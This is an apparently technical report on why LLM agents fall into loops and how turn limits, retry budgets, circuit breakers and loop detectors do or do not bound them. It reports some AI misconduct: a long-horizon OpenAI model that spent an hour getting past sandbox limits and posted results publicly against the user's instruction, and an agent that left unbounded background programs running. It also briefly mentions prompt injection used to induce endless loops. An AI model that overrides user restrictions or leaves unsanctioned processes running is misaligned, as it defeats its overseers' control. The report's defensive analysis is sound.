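A small model trained to imitate a teacher model can get stuck restating a fact if it always picks the most likely next step, because it faces the same choice each time. In another kind of loop, the model makes progress but keeps making the same mistake. One model made an error while counting numbers divisible by 22, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same error several more times. A higher temperature breaks most loops by adding randomness, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher because they were still too unlikely to choose the correct step.

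In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how such loops begin, using 700 problems they wrote to provoke them, including long divisions and logic puzzles. Loops in the models' sentences tended to start when the model couldn't find a solution but kept starting new attempts with words like "But" and "Wait". In a model they examined closely, the sentences returned to the same few internal states before they began to repeat word for word. Once the recent text had become repetitive, the model's attention to that text kept the loop going.

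On these problems, one small open model looped 62% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped about 5% of the time with reasoning turned on. Neither of those two looped on two ordinary benchmarks. Both are from 2025, and newer models probably get stuck this way less often. These loops stay inside the model's reasoning, so they waste tokens but don't repeat actions such as charging a card. An agent's loop also includes tool calls, so it depends partly on what the tools return.

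### Errors that don't help and checks that never pass

When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the history, on the assumption that the model will then try something else. Gumaan tested this assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The measure, called the corrective gain, compares how likely the model is to write the failed call before and after the failure enters the history:

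G = log P(failed call | history before the failure) − log P(failed call | history with the call and its error)

G is positive when the record discourages a repeat. It was negative for all six models, which means the record encouraged repeats. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the one that had failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and 83% of the effect remained, so the harm came mainly from having the text of the call in the history, where the model could copy it. Shortening the error message or telling the model not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure altogether made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because that left the model with the same history that had led it to the failed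 call.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to current agents. Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, so the models were unlikely to write such calls without first seeing them. Larger models in the same family were also less affected, and after a timeout, the frontier models in Li's LIMBO benchmark nearly always checked what had happened before retrying.

Better wording can't help if the check is impossible to satisfy. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, asked GPT-6 Astra whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Working alone, it answered correctly in four calls. In a version with several agents, a verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that nobody could determine the answer.

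The invoice agent could get stuck in the same way if it were told to continue until the accounts show the invoice as paid, but the accounts update only overnight. If the $120 charge succeeds in the morning, the accounts will still list the invoice as overdue every time the agent checks that day, and the agent will have hours to try something else.

### Summaries that lose what the agent has done

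Long runs outgrow the model's context window, so harnesses replace older history with a summary. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how this summarizing affects repetition on CodeGym, a benchmark in which agents solve problems through long series of tool calls. They counted a loop when an agent repeated an earlier call with the same arguments and got the same result. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

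| What the agent's history contained | Runs with at least one loop |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 29.0% |
| A summary once the history passed 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| A summary once the history passed 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| A summary plus an explicit record of past actions | 52.0% to 62.7% |

To test whether the missing record was responsible, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories, removed the most recent completed call from each, and had the model choose its next action with and without that record. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. This fits Gumaan's result for deleted failures, since both experiments returned the model to the situation in which it had made the call. But keeping the record isn't enough to prevent repetition over a whole run. In a quarter of runs with summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context.

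Newer models are affected too. With a full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models, but it looped 2.9 times as often when it worked from summaries. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the summarised group included only runs long enough to need a summary, and longer runs have more chances to loop. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which agents restarted from the same point in a task with either the recent history or a summary of it. Across 590 such points, the summary made agents repeat earlier steps more and fetch the same information again.

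Fetching information again can be a sensible way for an agent to recover what it has lost. In *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026), a method that compresses the model's internal memory raised the share of near-duplicate searches from 11.7% to as much as 21.3%, but the agent's answers stayed about as accurate.

Sourati and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models. They tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that involved finding answers in files, databases, documents and web pages. One version of the harness replaced the full history with a short working memory, which the model rewrote after every step. With this memory, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated actions somewhat more often, but the overall pattern of their runs hardly changed.

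By contrast, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs on one benchmark reached 100 or more model calls with the working memory, and none did without it. In one task, GPT-5.5 had recorded its answer by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to verify it. Rewriting the memory takes an extra call at each step, which alone would roughly double the count, but GPT-5.5 made about nine times as many calls. Its average cost per task rose from $0.34 to $2.67.

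Lost information doesn't explain most of this repetition. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, 81% of repeated actions rechecked a value that was still in the working memory. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, only 14% did, and most repeats were to recover information dropped when the memory was rewritten. Loops were most common in long tasks with many intermediate values, regardless of how the model behaved with a full history. A better summary would therefore reduce repeats caused by lost results, but not rechecks of results the agent still has.

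Keeping an agent's full history can also lead to errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their history contains their own earlier errors, and that showing them only the most recent turns improved performance. That works only when the agent doesn't need to know what it did earlier, which rules out most tasks involving payments.

### Do loops cause failure?

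Runs with loops fail more often, but this could be because loops waste the agent's time, because an agent that is already failing starts to loop, or because hard tasks cause both. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found a correlation of −0.69 between action loops and success. Their agents had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in ways the agent has to discover. The agent had 20 moves, and a loop was any sequence of three or more moves that occurred at least twice in one run.

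The correlation comes from a simulated lockbox operated by GPT-4o. Zenkri and Brock sometimes misreported the result of a move, telling the agent that a part had stayed still when it had moved, or the reverse. With accurate reports, the agent opened the box in 23% of attempts. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded 2.85 times as often, and loops were about 26% less common. A possible reason is that a failed move leaves the box unchanged, so an accurate report gives the agent the same information as before and nothing to prompt a different move.

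The researchers controlled how often the reports were false, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that false reports helped this model with this puzzle, but weaker evidence that loops caused the failures. An attempt that opens the box ends early, while a failed one uses all 20 moves and gives sequences more chances to recur, so successful attempts would contain fewer loops even if loops did no harm. The false reports may also have helped in another way, such as by leading the agent to try moves it would otherwise have ruled out. Zenkri and Brock present loops only as a possible explanation, and note that GPT-4o and o1, the model they used on a physical lockbox, are no longer state of the art.

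Other studies also leave open whether repetition causes agents to fail. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), agents repeated steps in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks and still succeeded in 14 of those 44. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one, but harder tasks could account for part of the gap. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 agent runs in which longer runs failed more often overall, but less often once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

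Removing the loops is a more direct test. Chen and colleagues trained models to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the one that had continued it. For Qwen3-8B, the share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The smaller model seems to have looped mostly because it couldn't do the tasks. The larger model may have succeeded more often because it could use the steps it saved, although the training could also have improved its choices in other ways.

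### Agents that keep each other going

When two agents can message each other, each reply can become the prompt for the next. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tried to produce such a loop in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). For two weeks, twenty researchers tested agents that ran around the clock on isolated virtual machines. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, control of their machine's command line and access to the chat service Discord, and they could schedule tasks for later.

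Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. This false alarm gave Shapira and colleagues the idea of trying to start a real loop. They had someone other than the owner make four attempts, using agents called Ash and Flux that both ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

| What the person asked for | What happened |
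| --- | --- |
| Ash should check its files until nothing had changed | Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped |
| Ash should record the time of each check in a file and monitor that same file | Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete |
| Ash should compare notes with Flux | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and ended the conversation after about six minutes |
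| Ash and Flux should each answer the other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question | The conversation continued for at least nine days |

The nine-day conversation began with a question about how agents should coordinate, and the agents went on to design a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. Flux also scheduled a recurring task to check for new messages from Ash, again with no end date. The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens when Shapira and colleagues reported it, and it stopped only when the owner intervened.

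The conversation used less than half as many tokens as Codex CLI used in an average LIMBO episode. The agents were following instructions to answer every message, with no rule for when to stop. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a request has no stopping point than of agents falling into loops by themselves. The background programs are more worrying, because they would have kept running even if the conversation had ended. When the person asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down, but it left the existing programs running and offered to build a larger version.

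Researchers had already seen similar behaviour in systems whose agents work together on one task. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of such systems into 14 types, including step repetition. Shapira and colleagues report that this study found circular exchanges and conversations that used up tokens in seven frameworks. Sourati and colleagues have since found that a working memory that shortens the history raised the share of runs with 100 or more model calls by about 6 percentage points for a single agent and by 10 points for a team with a planner, specialist agents and a verifier. The verifier in such a team can send a specialist's work back to be redone, and a single agent's harness has no equivalent step.

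### Persistence as a trained habit

Developers want agents that don't give up at the first obstacle, so training may reward continuing even when the agent should stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment they ran in. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways around those limits.

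In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat, but the task's public instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole runs rather than single actions, and later restored limited access.

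The comparison with earlier models suggests that something in the new model's development made it more persistent. OpenAI doesn't say that a reward for persistence caused the behaviour, although the blogger thezvi describes the model as trained to keep working without giving up. Greater ability could also have contributed, since a more capable model is more likely to find a way past an obstacle if it keeps looking. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer, so some of the apparent stubbornness may come from forgetting instructions.

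There is more direct evidence that training can change how much a model repeats itself. Chen and colleagues cite RAGEN, a 2025 study which showed that reinforcement learning over many turns can trap agents in repetitive reasoning. But in their own experiments, penalising looping actions during training reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 15.0%.

The agent in OpenAI's example spent an hour trying different actions rather than repeating one call. This still counts as runaway repetition, because the user had ruled out the goal from the start and no further attempt could serve the task.

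### Inputs that induce loops

Someone who doesn't control an agent can also make it loop. One way is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. According to Shapira and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) induced endless action loops this way with a success rate of over 80%. That rate applies to the agents they tested and isn't a good estimate for current ones.

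The requests to Ash and Flux were ordinary messages with no hidden instructions, sent by a person with no authority over the agents, yet they used the owner's computing resources. Only one of the four requests led to a long conversation. Ash handled the simplest request well by deciding for itself when the files had stopped changing. The monitoring request was riskier because each check altered the file Ash was supposed to watch.

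### When every call is valid

The invoice agent could run into any of these problems without a single network fault.

| Cause | What the invoice agent might do | What the outside services receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model avoids a hard step | It can't resolve a disputed total, so it looks up the customer's record again and again | Valid lookups, all answered correctly |
| A check can't pass yet | It sends a reworded reminder each time the accounts still show "overdue" | Several different emails, each delivered once |
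| A summary drops the payment | It charges the card again | A new charge, usually with a new idempotency key |
| Another agent keeps answering | It thanks the customer's agent, which thanks it in return | New messages, each delivered once |
| Training rewards persistence | It offers a new payment plan every time the customer declines one | A series of different, correctly formed offers |
| An outsider asks for endless updates | It emails a status report every hour | Reports with different times and contents |

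No request in the table times out or returns an error, so retry limits and circuit breakers never trigger. An idempotency key derived from the invoice can stop the second charge, but not the reminders, thank-you messages or offers, because each of those is a new request.

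## How well do turn limits, retry caps and budgets bound an agent?

A limit on the whole run can stop the reminders, thank-you messages and payment offers that an idempotency key lets through, because it counts what the agent does, whether or not it is a repeat. For the same reason, it can also cut off useful work. A limit of 50 turns stops an agent halfway through a long job as well as one sending its fiftieth reminder.

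Limits differ in what they count, and each leaves something out.

| What the limit counts | What usually enforces it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns | The harness | How many tools the agent calls in one turn |
| Attempts at one call | The network library or the harness | New calls that the model writes |
| Elapsed time | The harness | How much the agent does in that time, and programs it leaves running |
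| Tokens | The harness | What the tools cost and what they change |
| Money | The harness or the company that sells the model | Charges at other services, such as a rented server |
| Child agents | The program that starts them | How many turns each child takes |

### Defaults in four agent tools

LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, represents an agent as a graph of steps. LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives a default limit of 25, after which the run ends with an error. OpenAI's framework, the Agents SDK, counts turns. OpenAI's *Running agents* guide for the JavaScript version gives a default of 10 turns, after which the run also ends with an error. The Python guide, also titled *Running agents*, describes how a developer can return a prepared answer instead, such as "I couldn't finish within the turn limit."

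CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, allows 25 iterations per task by default. According to CrewAI's *Customizing Agents*, an agent that nears this limit tries its best to give a good answer. This is friendlier to the user than an error, but an agent that has handled only three of five invoices may not mention the other two. CrewAI can also limit the time a task takes, but codehalwell's *Agent API reference*, a third-party guide, lists no default time limit.

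Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has optional limits on turns and on dollars spent. The community page *CLI startup flags* notes that both work only in print mode, where a script gives the agent a task and nobody chats with it. Claude CLI Mastery's *Cap Turns for Safety* shows sample output from a run that reached its ten-turn limit while rewriting a login system. The result has the type "error_max_turns" and describes partial progress, but its separate error flag is false. A script that checks only that flag would treat the half-finished login system as complete.

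| Tool | Limit | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | 25 graph steps by default | The run ends with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns by default (JavaScript) | The run ends with an error, or in Python with an answer the developer prepared |
| CrewAI | 25 iterations per task by default | The agent tries to give a good answer |
| Claude Code in print mode | Turns and dollars, both optional | The run stops and returns an error type |

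These numbers can't be compared directly because the tools count different things. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi describes an agent that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a LangGraph limit of 50. A reply in the forum thread explains that each model call counts as one step, as does each round of tool calls, however many tools run in parallel. The run therefore used only about 35 steps.

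In the simplest LangGraph agent, N model calls alternate with N − 1 rounds of tools, and starting the graph takes one more step:

steps = 1 + N + (N − 1) = 2N

The default of 25 steps therefore allows 12 model calls. If the developer adds a component that runs as its own step before every model call, the total becomes 3N and the same limit allows only eight.

OpenAI's turn limit similarly doesn't cap tool calls. *Runner* defines a turn as one model call together with any tool calls that follow from it. An invoice agent that charges 20 customers at once uses a single turn, so the default limit of ten turns doesn't limit it to ten charges. The forum reply recommends separate limits on model calls and tool calls, for example 15 and 60, and a much higher graph limit in case something else loops.

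A limit may also fail to take effect in deployment. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf set LangGraph's recursion limit to 100, which worked on a local machine, but the deployed program still stopped at 25. The error made the problem obvious. If a developer had instead lowered the limit and the deployment had ignored it, nobody would have noticed until an agent ran for too long.

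### How small limits multiply

Suppose the network library, the harness and the model each make up to four attempts at the $120 charge. Each time the model calls the tool, the harness tries four times, and for each of those tries the library sends four requests:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests

Each layer behaved normally and would report at most four attempts for each request it received. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book on how the company runs its services, gives the same total of 64 for three layers of software above a database. It recommends retrying at only one layer, which would reduce the total to four. In an agent, though, the model's limit of four attempts is only an assumption. If the model runs for ten turns and attempts one charge per turn, the limits in the other two layers allow 160 requests.

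Token use grows faster than the number of turns, because the harness sends the whole history to the model each time. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, turn k sends 2,000k tokens, and n turns send

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1)

This comes to about 10 million input tokens for 100 turns and 1 billion for 1,000, roughly a hundredfold increase for ten times as many turns. A developer who raises a turn limit as a precaution may therefore raise the possible bill by much more than expected.

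Caching reduces the bill, because model providers charge less for text they have recently processed. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and everything except the newest 2,000 tokens is cached, 100 turns cost as much as 1.2 million full-price tokens and 1,000 turns as much as 102 million, still about 86 times more. Summarising the history helps more. If the harness caps the history at 200,000 tokens, 1,000 turns send about 190 million tokens before caching, though *DeLoop* (Chen et al.) found that summaries make some agents repeat themselves more.

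Child agents multiply the total again. Suppose each agent may take 50 turns and start three children, which may start their own, down to three levels below the first agent:

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents

40 × 50 = 2,000 turns

A developer who sees "maximum turns: 50" in the settings may not expect 40 agents to take 50 turns each, for a total of 2,000. One more level of agents would allow 121 agents and 6,050 turns. The total is bounded only if all the agents share one allowance, so that a parent that gives a child 20 turns has 20 fewer for itself.

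### When retries keep a service down

The 64 requests also affect the service that receives them, which other customers share. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes overloads that continue, often because of retries, after their original cause has gone.

Suppose a billing service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A network fault makes every request fail for a few seconds, and each client retries once, so the service receives 1,600 a second when the network recovers. It falls behind and processes requests whose clients have already given up. Nearly every new request then times out, and the clients retry those too. The overload continues until someone blocks traffic or turns off the retries, even though the service could handle its normal 800 requests a second.

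Limiting each request to one retry didn't prevent this, because every client stayed within the limit. *Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a retry budget, which lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. The service in the example would then receive fewer than 900 requests a second and could recover. Amazon's token bucket similarly limits retries across calls.

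A retry budget in the network library doesn't limit retries that the model issues itself. The library counts them as new requests, which increases the number of retries the budget allows. Careful agents also add traffic because they check before repeating an action. One failed charge could lead to a lookup, a second charge and another lookup. This is the right way to protect the customer, but thousands of agents doing it during an outage could help keep the service down. The harness could prevent this by counting every further call for the same step, including lookups, against the retry budget.

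### Loops that no limit covers

A limit somewhere in the program may not apply to the loop. Suppose one agent writes payment reminders and another checks them. The writer is limited to ten turns per draft, but whenever the checker rejects a draft, the program starts the writer again with ten new turns. Because nothing limits the number of rejections, the two agents could continue forever without the writer exceeding its limit. CrewAI's defaults could have a milder version of this problem. The third-party guide lists two retries after a task-level error, so if each retry restarts the count, a limit of 25 iterations would allow 75.

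*When Agents Do Not Stop* tests how often real programs contain loops like this. It introduces IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loop"), an analyser that examines source code without running it. IAL-Scan first records the program's loops, model and tool calls, data that grows from one round to the next, exits and limits. It then adds connections that the framework creates. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can link step A to step B and step B back to step A, which makes a loop even though the code contains no loop command.

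IAL-Scan combines all this into a graph and looks for groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other. It keeps a group only if the agent can reach it in normal use and the repeated part calls a model or tool or makes the stored data grow. It drops ordinary loops, such as one that reads a long list page by page. For each remaining loop, it identifies what determines whether the loop continues, such as a counter, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. Finally, it checks whether the loop has an effective bound. A framework's default limit counts if it covers the loop, but an exit that depends on the model's output doesn't.

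One of the loops is in the open-source project Bisheng, in code that connects to a model from the company Moonshot. The program calls the model again whenever a reply ends in a tool request. If the request is for a web search, the program first adds it to the history. If it is for any other tool, a "break" command exits the smaller loop that goes through the tools in one reply, but not the loop that calls the model. The program then calls the model again with the same text, so the loop can end only if the model replies differently.

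The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python agent projects with at least one star on GitHub. Its code analysis found 340 possible unbounded loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then removed those that seemed harmless, leaving 74. Two researchers read the code for each of these and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. The other six loops had effective limits that the analyser had missed, such as a counter elsewhere in the program.

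| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Steps in a workflow that lead back to earlier ones | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Agents that start, delegate to or evaluate other agents | 5 | 4 |

The largest group consists of retries, which developers usually add to make a program more reliable. In a project called LiteRAG, a planner asks the model for a plan until it gets one it can read, so a model that keeps producing badly formatted plans will keep getting the same request. In an NVIDIA project, if the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." and tries again, with no limit. If a program runs such a loop inside a single LangGraph step, LangGraph's limit won't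 stop it, because the graph never moves on to the next step.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers examined extra alerts from two other methods and confirmed seven missed loops. They searched only the 264 projects that already had a candidate, so they have no estimate of missed loops in the other 6,285. GPT-5.5's filtering also varied, and two repeats of the whole analysis found 64 and 60 of the 68 loops.

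On the other hand, an unbounded loop may never run away. The reviewers confirmed the loops by reading code, which shows that they have no guaranteed end but not how often a model would fail to end them. A capable model will nearly always produce a readable plan within a few tries. The loops matter most when something unusual happens, such as an update that changes the model's output format, or when someone deliberately sends the agent input it can't process.

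Coding agents can find some of these loops, although less reliably. With three minutes per project, OpenAI's Codex found 50 of the 68 and raised 140 alerts, compared with 74 from IAL-Scan. Codex ran out of time or failed in 75 of the 264 projects. The comparison favours IAL-Scan, because IAL-Scan was used to find the 68 loops.

The study leaves out purely semantic loops, in which an agent makes no progress but nothing in the code shows it. An invoice agent with a limit of 100 turns counts as bounded, even if it spends all 100 sending reminders to a customer who has already paid. The harms the study counts concern cost and capacity. It classed 65 of the 68 loops as able to run up model costs and tie up the model service, and 19 as able to fill the context window, but it didn't count how many could repeat a payment or an email.

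The researchers recommend that frameworks set default budgets, apply them to the whole loop, and warn developers about loops that no limit covers. This would help with nested agents, where the current rules are hard to work out. A question on LangChain's forum, *How do subgraphs and recursion_limit interact?*, lists ten assumptions about how LangGraph counts steps when one graph runs inside another, including two about which graph's limit applies and whether the inner graph's steps count towards it.

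### What a limit interrupts

A limit can do harm even when it works as intended. Suppose the invoice agent charges the card on its tenth turn and reaches its limit before it can update the accounts. The accounts still list the invoice as overdue, so the next run may charge the card again. Durable execution and compensation can help fix the mismatch, but the agent would have finished without them if it had been allowed two more turns.

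A run that hits its limit may also lose the record of the agent's work. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes runs that reached their turn limit while calling tools. Some of the work appeared to be complete, but the developer couldn't retrieve the last tool result. Catching the error and trying one more round produced the same error. If the missing result had been a payment receipt, the developer would have had to look up the charge with the payment provider.

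The LangGraph forum thread describes two ways to avoid this. The program can save the agent's state after every step and read it back after the error, or it can use limits on model and tool calls that end the run normally. The saved state also lets the program resume with a higher limit. In the reply's example, a run stops at 50 steps and continues with a limit of 200. This is useful when a person has reviewed the run and decided that it should continue. If the program always resumes automatically, the effective limit is the higher one, or there is no limit if it keeps resuming.

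It is better for an agent to stop at a safe point than at an exact number of turns. A harness could check before a group of writes whether enough turns remain to finish them, and begin the writes only if there are enough. It could also reserve the last few turns for closing tasks, such as recording a payment the agent has already made. The hard maximum therefore has to be somewhat higher than the number of turns at which the agent stops taking on new work.

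Long tasks make it harder to choose a limit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* warns that complex graphs may reach the default limit in normal use, and its example raises the limit to 1,000. For a simple agent, that allows 500 model calls, which would send about 250 million tokens in total if each turn added 2,000 and each call resent the full history. LangChain's coding tool rejects limits below 25 because, according to *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, a lower limit would break valid runs.

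A limit high enough for the longest legitimate task will be loose for all the others. In tests by Sourati and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rechecked one answer about 300 times, which a limit of 500 calls would not have stopped. A limit of 50 would have, but it would also have cut off nirgi's successful run, which took 77 model and tool calls.

Setting the limit for each type of task narrows this gap. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* documents a tool that calculates a turn limit from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed, unless the developer sets an exact number. An agent that collects one invoice could get ten turns, while one that rewrites a login system could get 300. The estimate can still be wrong, and an agent can charge a customer twice within ten turns.

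### Spending alerts and hard stops

A spending limit accounts for the cost of each turn, which a turn limit can't do. It can either alert someone when spending passes a threshold or end the run. An alert doesn't interrupt the run, but it relies on someone reading it. If a looping agent costs $5 a minute and nobody reads a midnight alert until 8 a.m., the agent will have spent another $2,400 by then.

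An agent can overspend even a budget that forces it to stop. Ozmen, in *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, gave Claude Code a budget of $0.05 and asked for a 5,000-word essay. The agent wrote the whole essay, which cost $0.152, because it checks the budget only between turns. In a test described in LinuxJedi's *When the Docs Fall Short*, a run with a $0.01 budget stopped with an error after spending about $0.084. The agent had written only 48 tokens, but the input was nearly 32,000 tokens, so the first reply would probably have exceeded any budget that small.

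With checks between turns, the most an agent can spend is

budget + cost of the last turn

An extra ten cents hardly matters on a $50 budget. The excess grows if several agents share the budget, since each of the 40 agents in the earlier example could finish a turn after the money had run out. A harness can avoid this by reserving the maximum cost of a turn before running it, and not running it if too little money remains.

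A budget per run also doesn't limit the number of runs. A scheduled job that starts an agent every hour with a $2 budget can spend $48 a day without any run exceeding its budget. Claude Code's structured output includes the total cost of each run, so the script that starts the runs can add up the costs and stop at a daily maximum. An account-wide limit at the model provider would be harder to bypass, but it would also stop every other agent that uses the account, including any partway through a set of writes.

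OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for language model applications. The entry covers attacks that run up a company's bill ("denial of wallet") and recommends rate limits, user quotas, timeouts and restrictions on the total number of actions, among other measures. Rate limits and quotas on users' requests work against someone who sends thousands of requests, but they do little about an agent that turns a single request into thousands of model calls. Timeouts and limits on total actions matter more for runaway agents.

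None of these budgets limits what the agent does with other people's money. Claude Code's dollar limit applies to the cost of calling the model. An invoice agent that spends three cents on each turn could charge a customer $120 on each of more than 30 turns before it reached a budget of $1.

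## Can a circuit breaker or loop detector tell repetition from progress?

Turn limits and budgets end a run at a preset threshold, whether or not the agent is making progress. Circuit breakers and loop detectors react to what happens during the run, so in principle they could stop a stuck agent early and let a productive one continue. But a standard circuit breaker counts errors, and many agent loops produce none. Loop detectors catch the simplest loops but also interrupt some useful work.

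### Why the breaker stays closed

Suppose a circuit breaker opens after five failed calls in a row, and an invoice agent has instructions to continue until the accounts show a payment. If the customer doesn't pay but the agent's calls succeed, the breaker won't open and the agent will keep repeating them.

| Turn | What the agent does | What the service returns | Failures in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
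| 1 | Looks up the invoice | "Overdue" | 0 |
| 2 | Emails a reminder | "Sent" | 0 |
| 3 | Looks up the invoice | "Overdue" | 0 |
| 4 | Emails a reworded reminder | "Sent" | 0 |
| … | … | … | 0 |
| 40 | Emails the 20th reminder | "Sent" | 0 |

Lowering a circuit breaker's failure threshold wouldn't stop an agent whose repeated calls all succeed, because there are no failures to count. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a developer describes an agent that called its tool successfully each time and then kept going, in some cases for 37 hours.

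A breaker can also count something other than errors. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up an agent's bill, proposes one breaker that ends a session when its total cost passes a limit and another that reacts to sudden growth in the prompt. If p₁ is the number of tokens in the first prompt and Δp is the increase since the previous turn, the growth breaker's moderate setting triggers when

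Δp > 10,000, or Δp / p₁ > 3 and Δp > 2,000

This would catch a tool that suddenly returns an enormous document. The reminder loop might add 300 tokens per turn, so only the cost limit would stop it, and that limit would also stop a useful run that cost the same.

### What a stopped agent should receive

If the email service does fail five times and the breaker opens, the model receives another error and may try to work around it, for instance by writing a script that sends the message.

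Refusing repeated calls has the same weakness. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused any exact repeat and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed repeat calls in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% without the blocker. The model had to write every refused call in full, so the blocker saved no tokens.

OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, the guide to a detector in a library for building agents, warns that if calls are blocked but the run is never stopped, a model can keep retrying forever unless another limit applies. ("Doom loop" is a common name for an agent stuck repeating itself.) The harness should therefore first give the model an instruction, such as "The email service is down. Don't send this reminder another way. Write your report and stop." If the model carries on, the harness should end the run and send a final status to the person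 or program that started it.

Some tasks need a person to take over. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests coding agents on obstacles such as a disk they can't write to. The agents can finish with a report that marks the work as unverified or hand the task to a person. Handing the task over at the first error also counts as a failure, because some errors, such as a Git command that fails once, disappear on a retry.

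*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when an agent can't finish a task, it should explain what it completed and why it stopped, suggest a next step, and save its state so the task can resume. An invoice agent should also list every payment whose outcome is unknown, or the next run may try to collect it again.

### Identical calls in a row

The simplest loop detector compares each tool call's name and arguments with those of earlier calls. The coding agents opencode and Crush use this rule, as do the agent framework AG2 and the open-source agent OpenClaw. Crush's thresholds come from its source file *loop_detection.go*, AG2's from *LoopDetector* and OpenClaw's from *Tool-loop detection*.

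| Software | What triggers it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| opencode | 3 identical calls in a row | Can ask the user for approval |
| OpenClaw | 3 identical calls in a row, then 20 | Adds a note telling the model to change its approach, then ends the turn |
| OpenRouter | A streak of 2 repeats, then 3, then 6 | Logs the streak, then refuses the call, then ends the run |
| AG2 | 3 identical calls in a row | Issues a warning |
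| Crush | One call more than 5 times in the last 10 steps | Reports a loop |

Google's coding agent Gemini CLI tells the model to step back the first time it detects identical calls and stops the run the second time, according to *Module loop_guard*, the documentation of a detector modelled on Gemini CLI.

This rule catches some loops sooner than turn limits do. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. Its developers added a check on the last 20 calls because their existing limits were too coarse, and the check catches such loops within three repetitions.

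An agent can escape the rule by changing a single character. A new timestamp in the arguments makes every call look different, and in OpenClaw any other call in between resets the count. OpenRouter keeps counting even when the agent uses other tools, and it lets developers choose which arguments to compare. For example, a developer could leave out the timestamp or ignore capitalization in a search.

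The thresholds are also too high to protect customers. Suppose the invoice agent repeats the $120 charge with the same arguments and no idempotency key. OpenClaw adds its note to the third charge, when the customer has already paid $360. It refuses the 20th, after the customer has paid $2,280. OpenRouter counts identical calls within one turn as a single call, because the model hasn't yet received a result that should change its next call. That is sensible for detecting a stuck model, but five identical charges in one turn would not trigger it.

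### Unchanged results and repeating cycles

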